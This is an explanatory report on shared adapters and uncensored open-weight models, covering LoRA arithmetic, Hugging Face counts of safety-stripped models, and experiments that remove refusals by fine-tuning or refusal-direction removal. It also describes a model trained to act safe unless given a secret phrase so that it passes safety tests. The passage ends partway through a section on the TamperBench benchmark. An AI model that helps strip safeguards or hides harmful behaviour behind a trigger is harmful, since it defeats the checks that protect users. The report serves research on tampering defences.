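# Shared Adapters and Fine-Tunes That Remove AI Safety Training or Instil Political Values: The Evidence

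## What adapters, fine-tunes and model hubs are

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the model only through a chat page or a paid connection. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own computers and change them. Many people who do so share the results on a model hub, a site for uploading and downloading models, of which Hugging Face is the largest. Most of these uploads have ordinary purposes, such as improving how a model writes code or making its files smaller. But a keyword search in Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found thousands of uploads with labels suggesting that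 someone had weakened their safeguards. People have also trained models to speak for an ideology or to persuade.

### Weights and safety training

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection, and picks up grammar, facts, code and other patterns that help it do so. A pretrained model doesn't consistently answer questions or decline them, so the second stage trains it to do both. Sokhansanj describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of judgements but adjusts the weights directly, without the second model. If the judges prefer a polite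 refusal to a plan for committing fraud, the model learns to refuse. Safety training is the part of the second stage that teaches this kind of behaviour.

Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and facts, and the refusals exist only as a pattern in those weights. A company that runs a model for the public can add checks around it, such as a filter that screens each request, but the filter runs on the company's servers and does not come with the download. Anyone who has the weights can therefore change what safety training added by training the model further on examples in which it complies. A second method, refusal-direction removal (hobbyists call it abliteration), needs no further training and instead edits the weights to suppress an internal signal that precedes a refusal. Published experiments have found both methods cheap. An uncensored model is an open-weight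 model that someone has deliberately altered, by either method, so that it refuses little or nothing.

People want open weights largely because they are free to retrain them. Hugging Face (2026), in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, points to governments and public institutions that can fine-tune a model on local data under their own laws.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

The straightforward way to fine-tune a model is to update every weight. For a large model this takes a great deal of memory, and it leaves the trainer with a second file as big as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. They froze the original weights and trained a small correction to them. For each matrix of weights that the method touches, the formula is

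W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where

- W is the base model's matrix, a grid of numbers with d rows and k columns, which stays frozen;
- W′ is the matrix that the altered model uses in its place;
- B is a grid with d rows and r columns, and A a grid with r rows and k columns; training changes only these two;
- r, the rank, is a whole number that the trainer picks, far smaller than d or k;
- α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts.

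The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the correction can shift every weight in the matrix. The low rank limits how varied the shifts can be, because each row of BA is a weighted sum of the same r rows of A. Training begins with every entry of B set to zero, which makes BA zero, so the altered model starts out identical to the base model and gradually moves away from it.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning adjusts them all. At rank 16, LoRA instead trains two smaller matrices, B and A, which each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. Together that is 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as full fine-tuning adjusts. Doubling the rank doubles this share. The share is often lower over a whole model, because an adapter can leave many matrices unchanged. In the worked example in Hugging Face's *Quicktour*, a tutorial for its adapter software,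 LoRA trains 0.04% of a model with about 1.2 billion weights.

Adapters lower the hardware cost of training and shrink the saved file by a much larger factor. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, about a ten-thousandth of the size. A person can upload 35 megabytes from a home connection in seconds, and a site can store many such files at little cost. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapters plus the one base model they share would fill about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies. An adapter does not make the model cheaper to run, however, because the user still has to load all 350 gigabytes of the base model.

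Hu and colleagues guessed that a small correction is enough because the change a model needs for a new task is simple compared with the model itself. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. They tested tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, so the result does not by itself show whether so low a rank is enough to change a model's refusals or politics. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning, and cites earlier evidence that it learns less but also forgets less. That trade-off may suit somebody who wants to change a model's manner and keep its knowledge.

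### Four forms of sharing

*Model Cards*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for uploaders, distinguishes four ways one model can derive from another: as an adapter, a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized version.

An adapter is shared as a small file that works only when loaded with its base model, which the user downloads separately. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, recommends keeping the adapter as a separate file in its documentation for people who want to keep one base model running and swap adapters in and out.

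A full fine-tune is a complete set of weights that takes up gigabytes and loads like any other model. People usually share models edited by refusal-direction removal as complete sets of weights too, although this kind of edit doesn't require further training.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average. According to *Model Merging* (2026), merging can require little more than choosing the proportions, and people do it on consumer hardware. It estimates that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, but that share doesn't describe the whole hub. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges considerably rarer than the other forms. Sokhansanj notes that people can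 merge a model that has lost its safeguards with a more capable one, weakening the safeguards of the result.

A compressed, or quantized, copy stores the same model at lower numerical precision. A model with 8 billion weights fills 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, and an ordinary laptop can hold the smaller version. Compression can make a model somewhat less accurate, but Sokhansanj judges the quality good enough for most practical uses. Of the four forms, compressed copies do the most to let people without special hardware run large models. Much of the compressing is done by redistributors, accounts that mainly re-upload other people's models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries between the makers of base models and their users, which compresses, adapts and repackages the models. One such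 account, Unsloth, ranked third among all sources of derived models in Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures, as quoted by Constellation Research, behind Alibaba's Qwen family and Google.

The forms can be converted into one another, which makes them hard to count. The owner of an adapter can do the sum in the formula once, store W′ in place of W, and upload the result as a complete model. (The field also calls this merging, though only one model is involved.) The new file has the same size and shape as the base model, and its format doesn't show that an adapter produced it. The practice is routine. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), a project that trains concern for the welfare of humans, animals and AI systems into open-weight models, merges by default on ordinary, dense models. A count of adapter files therefore misses adapters that have been merged into complete models.

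The conversion is not always faithful either. On one run with a large model, the same researchers found that the adapter's changes were smaller than the smallest step the storage format could record. Rounding wiped out much of the training, and the merged model behaved like neither the base model nor the version they had trained. Tests of an adapter may therefore not apply to the merged upload.

Compressed copies, by contrast, inflate the count. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends a separate repository for them, so a single altered model can appear on the hub many times, at several precisions and under several accounts. Counting uploads therefore overstates the number of distinct alterations, while counting adapters understates it.

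### Altered weights and jailbreaks

All of this differs from jailbreaking, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safety training, for example by setting up a role-play or by putting the request in another language or a code. If the developer also runs the model, it can respond by screening for such prompts or retraining the model, and every user then has to use the patched version.

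Changes to a model's weights persist after a conversation ends. Sokhansanj stresses that an uncensored model complies by design, so its user needs no skill at prompting. The original developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's disk. It can make its next release harder to alter, but the old one remains in circulation.

The distinction also applies to politics. Anybody can instruct an ordinary chatbot to argue like a party loyalist, and it will do so while the instruction is in place. Fine-tuning a model on partisan text puts the slant into its weights, so it needs no instruction, and a user who downloads the model may not know about the slant. The two can be impossible to tell apart from their output alone. A screenshot of a chatbot reciting propaganda is little more than evidence that some model produced it under some prompt, which makes it hard to document how people use altered models.

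### What a hub hosts, shows and controls

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, roughly a public folder with its own page. The company says it reached 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* reports that the number of model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. Many of these are adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that people often use them after no more than a quick check. People also share models on Civitai (best known for image generators), the Chinese site ModelScope and the code-sharing site GitHub. Sokhansanj considers all three far less important than Hugging Face for language models.

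About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Longpre and colleagues found that the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, 2,875 different models in all, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's 2026 report gives the same percentage for the top 200 models overall, which looks like a mistake.) The fact that a model has been uploaded is therefore weak evidence that anyone uses it.

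Nearly everything a visitor reads about a model comes from the person who uploaded it. The main document is the model card, where the uploader can describe the model, its training data, its intended uses and its limits. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says the card is optional. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, and about 30% of derived models had cards marked as automatically generated. The uploader also states the licence and names the base model, though the hub tries to infer whether the new model is an adapter, a merge or something else. Even the warning that a model does not suit all audiences is a tag the uploader adds, and visitors can click past it.

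A researcher who wants to trace altered models must rely largely on these declarations. The family trees of Laufer and colleagues include only relationships recorded on Hugging Face, so a model whose maker named no parent is not linked to the model it came from. Counts also depend on how a derivative is defined. In early 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

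Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face publishes download figures per repository, not per user, and that it hides or does not track them for some repositories, including some uncensored models. One person who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day adds to the count each day. Longpre and colleagues had access to the company's internal logs, so they could limit the count to one download per user per day, which outside researchers cannot do.

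The uploader also has much of the control over access. They can turn on gating, which requires anyone who wants the files to log in and request access. On the *Hugging Face* download page for its Llama models, Meta asks users to give their details, accept the licence and wait for approval, which may take a few days. But in the settings that Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes for gated groups of models, approval is automatic by default, so anyone who agrees to share contact information gets access. Gating covers only one repository. Once users have the files, they can alter them and upload the result under another name, and Sokhansanj notes that third-party copies on the same hub may not require a login. Hugging Face can disable a repository, but this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

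## How many uncensored models are shared on Hugging Face

Nobody can test every model on Hugging Face to see whether it still refuses harmful requests. Installing a single model takes ten minutes or more, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). By June 2024 the hub held about 700,000 models, so installing them one after another would have taken more than 13 years. Researchers instead count uncensored models from what uploaders write about them: names, tags, model cards and declared parent models. Three groups have published totals this way, of 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360. Each group counted something different, even though the totals are similar.

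### Three counts and their methods

The simplest way to count uncensored models is a keyword search. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "unsafe", "unlock" and "role-play", and then dropped image generators and other models that don't produce text. This left 8,608 repositories under 1,303 accounts on 9 September 2025. Such a count can include models that aren't uncensored. For example, people train role-play models for many reasons, and these models may refuse harmful requests just as their base models do.

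Lin and colleagues also began with a search, using 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" along with the names of 41 mainstream models. With some additions from a directory and from existing applications, they had 17,104 candidates by July 2025. They then built a graph linking each model or dataset to whatever it came from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, and trained a neural network to label the rest from their descriptions and their neighbours in the graph. This method can catch a model whose card doesn't mention safeguards but lists a training dataset full of harmful answers. The network labelled 11,598 models as uncensored, or 68% of the candidates. Lin and colleagues describe these as discovered among more than 700,000 models, but the network was applied only to the 17,104 candidates.

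On labelled examples held back from training, about 99% of the models the classifier flagged as uncensored had that label, and it found about 99% of those that did. The figures for plain keyword matching were 83% and 74%. The researchers also put harmful requests to 84 of the flagged models and judged all of them uncensored. The 99% figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the uncensored examples came from models advertised as uncensored and the safety-trained ones came from companies and non-profits that document their training. Most of the difficult cases lie between those two groups.

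The latest and largest count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security research company 10a Labs. The company searched with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and added everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates and removed the 30% that GPT-5 labelled false hits. That left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026: 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's labels against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown.

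| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 | early March 2026 |
| Earliest uploads | no stated limit | no stated limit | January 2024 |
| Method | keyword search | search, then a classifier using a graph of derivations | search, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360, of which 178 are datasets |
| Compressed copies | at least 4,609 with files in a format for ordinary computers | 8,647 | 8,164 |
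| Accuracy of the labels | not reported | about 99% on labelled examples | not measured |

Even the largest total is a small part of Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. 10a Labs' count, excluding datasets, is 0.46% of that, or about one in 220.

### Why the totals don't add up to a trend

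All three groups searched the same site over overlapping periods, so adding their totals would count many repositories two or three times. The totals can't be read as a trend either. Lin and colleagues stopped collecting ten weeks before Sokhansanj but found 3,000 more. In date order, the figures would show the number of uncensored models falling by a quarter in the summer of 2025 and then rising by 44% by the following March, but the differences in method are more than large enough to produce both changes.

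One such difference is the definition of "uncensored". Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not anybody removed them. Their list therefore includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without moderation mechanisms, and several older models of the same sort. These models had no safeguards to remove, so they are not uncensored in the sense of having been deliberately altered.

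Compressed copies have a larger effect, making up 74.5% of Lin and colleagues' total and 66% of 10a Labs'. Sokhansanj did not count them separately, but 53.5% of the repositories in that study contain files in GGUF, a format people mostly use to run compressed models at home. Removing the copies leaves about 2,950 repositories from Lin and colleagues, 4,000 from Sokhansanj and 4,000 from 10a Labs (originals and merges together). These figures are rough because Sokhansanj's still includes copies in other formats and all three may include duplicates. Still, "three or four thousand altered models, most of them copied several times" summarizes the evidence better than any of the headline totals.

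Journalists have reported simpler counts of models that carry a given label. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published in May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the hub hosted more than 6,500 models with labels for abliteration, uncensored models or a popular removal tool. The second count covers more labels than the first, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth over those two months. Neither report separates copies from originals.

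NPR's tenfold rise at least compares counts of the same label, but part of it reflects a change in how people remove refusals. They mainly used fine-tuning before refusal-direction removal appeared in 2024. In mid-2025 Lin and colleagues still found more models made by training or fine-tuning (1,620) than by refusal-direction removal (548). By May 2026 models made by refusal-direction removal outnumbered those altered by other methods, according to research that NPR cites from NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. Some of the newer uploaders would presumably have fine-tuned a model if the easier method had not existed.

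### Growth after automation

Monthly figures from within one study are better evidence of growth because the method stays the same. 10a Labs dated each repository by its day of publication. In the 22 months before November 2025, producers (its word for accounts that remove safeguards themselves) uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month. Then a free tool came into use that removed a model's refusal direction with a single command, a job that had required working knowledge of the model's internals. Over the next four and a half months, producers uploaded about 338 a month.

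The timing makes the tool the obvious explanation for the increase, and the labels on the models mostly support this. None of the originals from October 2025 were made with the tool, but 132 were in November, or 55.5% of that month's total. In early 2026 its share was 54%, or roughly 180 of the 338 models a month. That leaves more than 150 a month from other or unrecorded methods, still well above the old rate of 89. So the tool probably accounts for most of the increase, but something else contributed too, possibly new base models. Sokhansanj noticed that earlier jumps in uploads tended to follow major releases, and that growth had slowed by the summer of 2025, when there were fewer of them.

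Two things may make the jump look bigger than it was. Repositories that their owners deleted before 10a Labs searched would be missing from the data, and older repositories have had more time to be deleted. Models made with a well-known tool may also be easier to find by keyword, since many uploaders put the tool's name in the title or tags. Neither effect seems likely to produce a near-quadrupling within a few months.

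The tool also brought in new people, and the number of producers grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. Its users uploaded an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data with refusals removed. About half of its users uploaded only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who fine-tuned. One account covered 72 base-model families in 79 days. These uploads increase the count much faster than they expand what users can do, because a person looking for an uncensored model needs only one good one.

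### Producers and redistributors

Many accounts remove safeguards from models, but copying the results is much more concentrated. In 10a Labs' data, 61% of producers published only one uncensored model, although 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. At least 1,011 accounts redistributed uncensored models, but three of them made 52% of the compressed copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The smallest of the three describes itself as part of the largest one's team, so the three accounts may be only two operations.

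Most of these redistributors are not producers, and only 24% of producers also redistribute. The redistributors may have no special interest in models without safeguards. The third account has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and its uncensored copies are a by-product of that work. The largest runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions, so its output depends partly on what users ask for.

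10a Labs calculates that each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but the copies are unevenly spread. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one prolific producer's 192 originals, or more than nine for each, while the remaining originals average just under two. Popular models are therefore the best protected against disappearing, because deleting an original does not remove the copies in other accounts.

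Sokhansanj found the same concentration with a different method. One account held 18.5% of the repositories, and the top 20 held 54%. For downloads the skew was greater still, with five accounts receiving 60.6% of them and 20 accounts 85.8%. (The article's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts. This must be a slip, because 20 accounts are only 1.5% of the total and already have 86%.)

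### From Western to Chinese base models

In the first quarter of 2024, 1% of the new repositories in 10a Labs' data were built on Chinese base models. That share rose to 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since ranged between 43% and 51%. Over the whole period, 57% of the repositories are built on Western models, 38% on Chinese models, and the rest on models from elsewhere or of unknown origin. Of the repositories built on Chinese models, 80% use Alibaba's Qwen family. Of those built on Western models, 52% use Meta's Llama, 17% Google's Gemma and 15% Mistral's models.

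Sokhansanj's figures support the same conclusion. Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and Gemma's from 4.2% to 11.9%. Llama remained the largest family overall, with 4,386 repositories.

10a Labs attributes the shift toward Chinese models to availability, and Qwen became one of the most widely modified families for every purpose over these years. The counts don't show that Chinese models are easier to strip of safety training, or that the people who alter models prefer Chinese ones. Individual producers' choices vary a lot. One of the most prolific takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while another takes 83% from Western ones. The quarterly shares also include compressed copies, so a few redistributors with a backlog of Qwen models could change the shares noticeably.

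### What downloads measure

Download counts are the only evidence researchers have of demand for these models. Sokhansanj obtained counts for 7,771 of the 8,608 repositories, which totalled 43.1 million downloads. At the time, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

Neither number measures how many people use these models. Repeat downloads inflate both, and a person who tries ten uncensored models adds at least ten to the first. The numbers can also understate use, because someone can download a file once, use it for years and pass it on to friends, and because downloads from other sites aren't counted. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms. 10a Labs found that 43% of GitHub applications that use uncensored models mention Ollama, a separate registry for running models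 locally, in their documentation, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

Use through paid hosting is probably a smaller gap in the evidence. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers.

The definition of an uncensored model affects download counts even more than upload counts. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total, four times Sokhansanj's figure. Five models account for a third of these downloads, three of them Mistral's own releases and two from the older GPT-Neo family. Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone has almost 20 million. People download these five as general-purpose models, so the total is not a measure of demand for AI without safeguards.

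It is unclear whether people mostly download the originals or compressed copies. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models received 10.1% of tracked downloads, but the same article attributes 21.5% of downloads to a single account that deals mainly in compressed copies and is the largest redistributor in 10a Labs' data. The 10.1% figure excludes a third of the repositories because their labels were unclear, which may explain the conflict.

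### How much of the supply is adapters

None of the three counts measures how many uncensored models people share as adapter files. 10a Labs sorts repositories into originals, copies, merges and datasets, and an adapter could be counted as an original without being identified as an adapter. Lin and colleagues come closest, with 358 uncensored models whose descriptions mention LoRA and 134 that mention QLoRA, a variant that saves memory by compressing the base model during training. Together these make up 88% of the 562 models whose makers named a training method. But LoRA and QLoRA are training methods, and the maker may have merged the adapter into the base model before uploading it. Another 1,058 trained or fine-tuned models have no stated method.

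A census in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found 8,530 repositories tagged as adapters of seven widely used base models on 24 November 2026. The paper also cites an earlier snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories across the hub. As elsewhere, downloads were concentrated, with 1% of the adapters in the census accounting for 30% of downloads in the previous 30 days. Kliukovkin recorded each adapter's technical settings but not its purpose, so the census doesn't show how many adapters remove refusals. A keyword search of the adapter repositories alone would give a first estimate.

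A count of adapter files would overstate the number that work. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) collected public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the base model with the most adapters at the time. After dropping those with no licence information, unsuitable formats or faulty weights, the researchers had 958 left. Some of these filters only served their experiment, but others removed defective files, such as those with weights of the wrong shape for the stated base model.

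Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked 80 adapters from Hugging Face for defects. They searched for adapters for two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, shuffled the results and took 40 for each. An adapter passed if it loaded, its settings file named exactly the right base model, and it changed that model's weights by more than a negligible amount. Six passed, all of them for Llama. Eighteen did not load. Of the 62 that did, 41 named a different base model and 11 barely changed the weights.

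The most common failure was a mismatched base model. Aharon and colleagues chose the base model, and an adapter failed if its maker had trained it for another one. Of the 27 Mistral adapters that loaded, 26 failed in this way, mostly because their makers had trained them for version 0.1 or 0.2. They may work on those versions. The audit measures how often a person who searches for a base model by name, picks an adapter from the results and loads it on the current version will get something its maker never intended. The sample follows Hugging Face's search ranking, so it doesn't represent all the adapters on the site. Samples of 40 adapters for each of three other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, gave similar results, with 12 of 120 passing.

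Loading an adapter on the wrong version of its base model often produces no error message, because an adapter can be added to any model of the same shape even though it was trained for one particular set of weights. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter described on its page as suitable for Llama 3.1, although its settings file listed Llama 3. When they added it to a merge of four sound adapters, the merged model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%, though its answers to short prompts still looked normal. Another adapter, supposedly for writing code, changed the weights so little that the model's answers were the same with or without it.

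The audit did not cover refusals, so adapters meant to remove them may fail at a different rate. An adapter trained for Llama 3 might still weaken the refusals of Llama 3.1, because the two models are closely related, while making the answers worse. Complete models avoid the problem of a mismatched base.

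## Experiments on removing safety training and on preventing its removal

Thousands of uncensored models exist partly because safety training is cheap to remove. Three groups of researchers showed how cheap it was in October 2023, a few months after Meta released Llama 2, and the cost has fallen a lot since. Developers and academics have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but their methods have so far had little success against anyone who makes a serious attempt. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, though only for some kinds of harm.

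### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models were the smallest chat version of Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service without access to its weights. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's policies. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers graded 5.

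| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and updated the weights only five times on Llama 2. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply more generally from a handful of cases. Going from 50 examples to 100 made little difference.

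OpenAI screened its customers' training data but flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Stricter screening might not have helped much, because Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that raised the harmfulness rate to as much as 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on Llama 2. Open-weight models can be fine-tuned without any screening.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found much the same in eight chat models from five organisations. The models had 7 or 13 billion weights each. A hundred examples and one hour on a GPU, a chip used to train models, were enough to make them comply with harmful requests. The researchers compared this with the roughly 100,000 examples used in the original safety training. Their test included 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which they had left out of the training examples. They trained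 the models only on single exchanges in English, but the models also complied in French and Chinese and over longer conversations.

Neither group had altered a large open-weight model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did so with an adapter, using one GPU and less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). Its scores on a test of academic knowledge and a test of common sense each rose by a hundredth, which is no real change. When the researchers instead tried a simple jailbreak prompt on the original Llama 2 models, the models still refused between 35% and 55% of requests.

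Lermen and colleagues kept their adapter and training data private, but the cost of repeating the work soon fell. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing a model's safety training took hundreds of hours of GPU time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, it took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. The resulting adapter can be under 100 megabytes, and once it is shared, anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can load it without paying to repeat the training.

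These experiments are better evidence of whether the models would comply with harmful requests than of how much harm they could cause. Lermen and colleagues searched the answers for stock refusal phrases, and on one of their two tests a person also read every answer to catch refusals the search had missed. This method counts confident nonsense as compliance. The grades that Qi and colleagues used come closer to measuring harm, but GPT-4 was judging whether an answer broke the companies' rules, which is easier than judging whether the advice would work. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of the time had limited potential for misuse.

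### Safety lost by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models on ordinary, harmless data, such as general instructions with helpful answers. After one pass through the data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of answers with the worst grade rose from about 5% to 32% when training on one dataset and 24% on another. Llama 2's share rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19% on three datasets. These increases are much smaller than those from deliberate removal, but people training on such data would have had no reason to expect them.

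The researchers offer two explanations. A model that learns something new may partly forget what it learned before, including when to refuse. Or the new examples, in which the model always helps, may counteract the older ones, in which it sometimes declined. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

Trainers can reduce the damage by mixing examples of refusals into the new data. With 500 examples, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its level before fine-tuning. With 1,000, it was 22.1%. This method only helps if the trainer knows and cares about the problem, so it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

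Counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face leave out models that lost safety training by accident, because someone who fine-tunes a model to write better French won't label it "uncensored" if they don't know its refusals have weakened. There could be a great many such models. Estimating how many would require testing a random sample of ordinary fine-tunes.

A trainer can hide a model's harmful behaviour from safety tests. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, 4.2% of its answers got the worst grade, close to the original model's 1.8%, but adding the phrase raised this to 63.3%. A hub that tested uploads with a standard list of harmful requests would probably have passed this model.

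### Why so little training is enough

A hundred examples are far too few to teach a model about hacking, fraud and explosives, and Yang and colleagues' models also answered questions on subjects the examples didn't cover. The models must have learned this material in pretraining, and safety training had only stopped them from using it. Qi and colleagues concluded that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that makes a similar point about fine-tuning in general. According to Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place, and a little further training brings them back.

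Refusal-direction removal is stronger evidence for this view because it uses no training examples. While a model processes text, its internal state at each point is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with that many dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties of the text or the coming answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction largely controls refusal in each chat model they examined. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers suppressed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing, and when they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. Suppressing a direction gives a model no new information, so the model must already have been able to produce the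 answers it gives afterwards.

Later work found several refusal directions rather than one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline for different reasons, such as being dangerous, lacking necessary details, or asking for something a language model can't do. Each set had its own direction. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

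Suppression was more selective. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, most of those refusals disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. An uncensored model may therefore still decline some requests for reasons unrelated to safety. The correction changes little for safety refusals, since one edit still removes most of them.

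An uncensored model is not necessarily knowledgeable. Removing refusals exposes what the model learned in pretraining, and in a small model that may be shallow or wrong.

### TamperBench

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against this kind of tampering, but for years they had no common way to compare them, and each group picked its own attacks, models and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models were from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Some had only been pretrained, while others had also been through the second stage. Five were versions of a single Llama 3 model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

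Two of the nine kinds of tampering use harmless data and represent a developer accidentally weakening a model. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples in different ways. The last leaves the weights unchanged and interferes with the model's internal activity while it runs.

How well fine-tuning works depends heavily on its settings, such as how far each batch of examples moves the weights. An attack that would break a model with good settings can fail with poor ones, so a defence tested only against poorly tuned attacks will look better than it is. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automatic search for effective settings for each of the 189 pairs of model and attack, with 40 trials per pair, or about 7,500 in all. For each pair, they kept the trial that made the model most harmful.

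Their one condition on the search was that the altered model lose no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The loss is relative, so a model that began with 45% of answers right had to keep at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search can select broken models. The most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on the test, and a model that damaged is unlikely to be much help to a criminal. One test is a crude measure of ability, but it seems good enough here. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on separate tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

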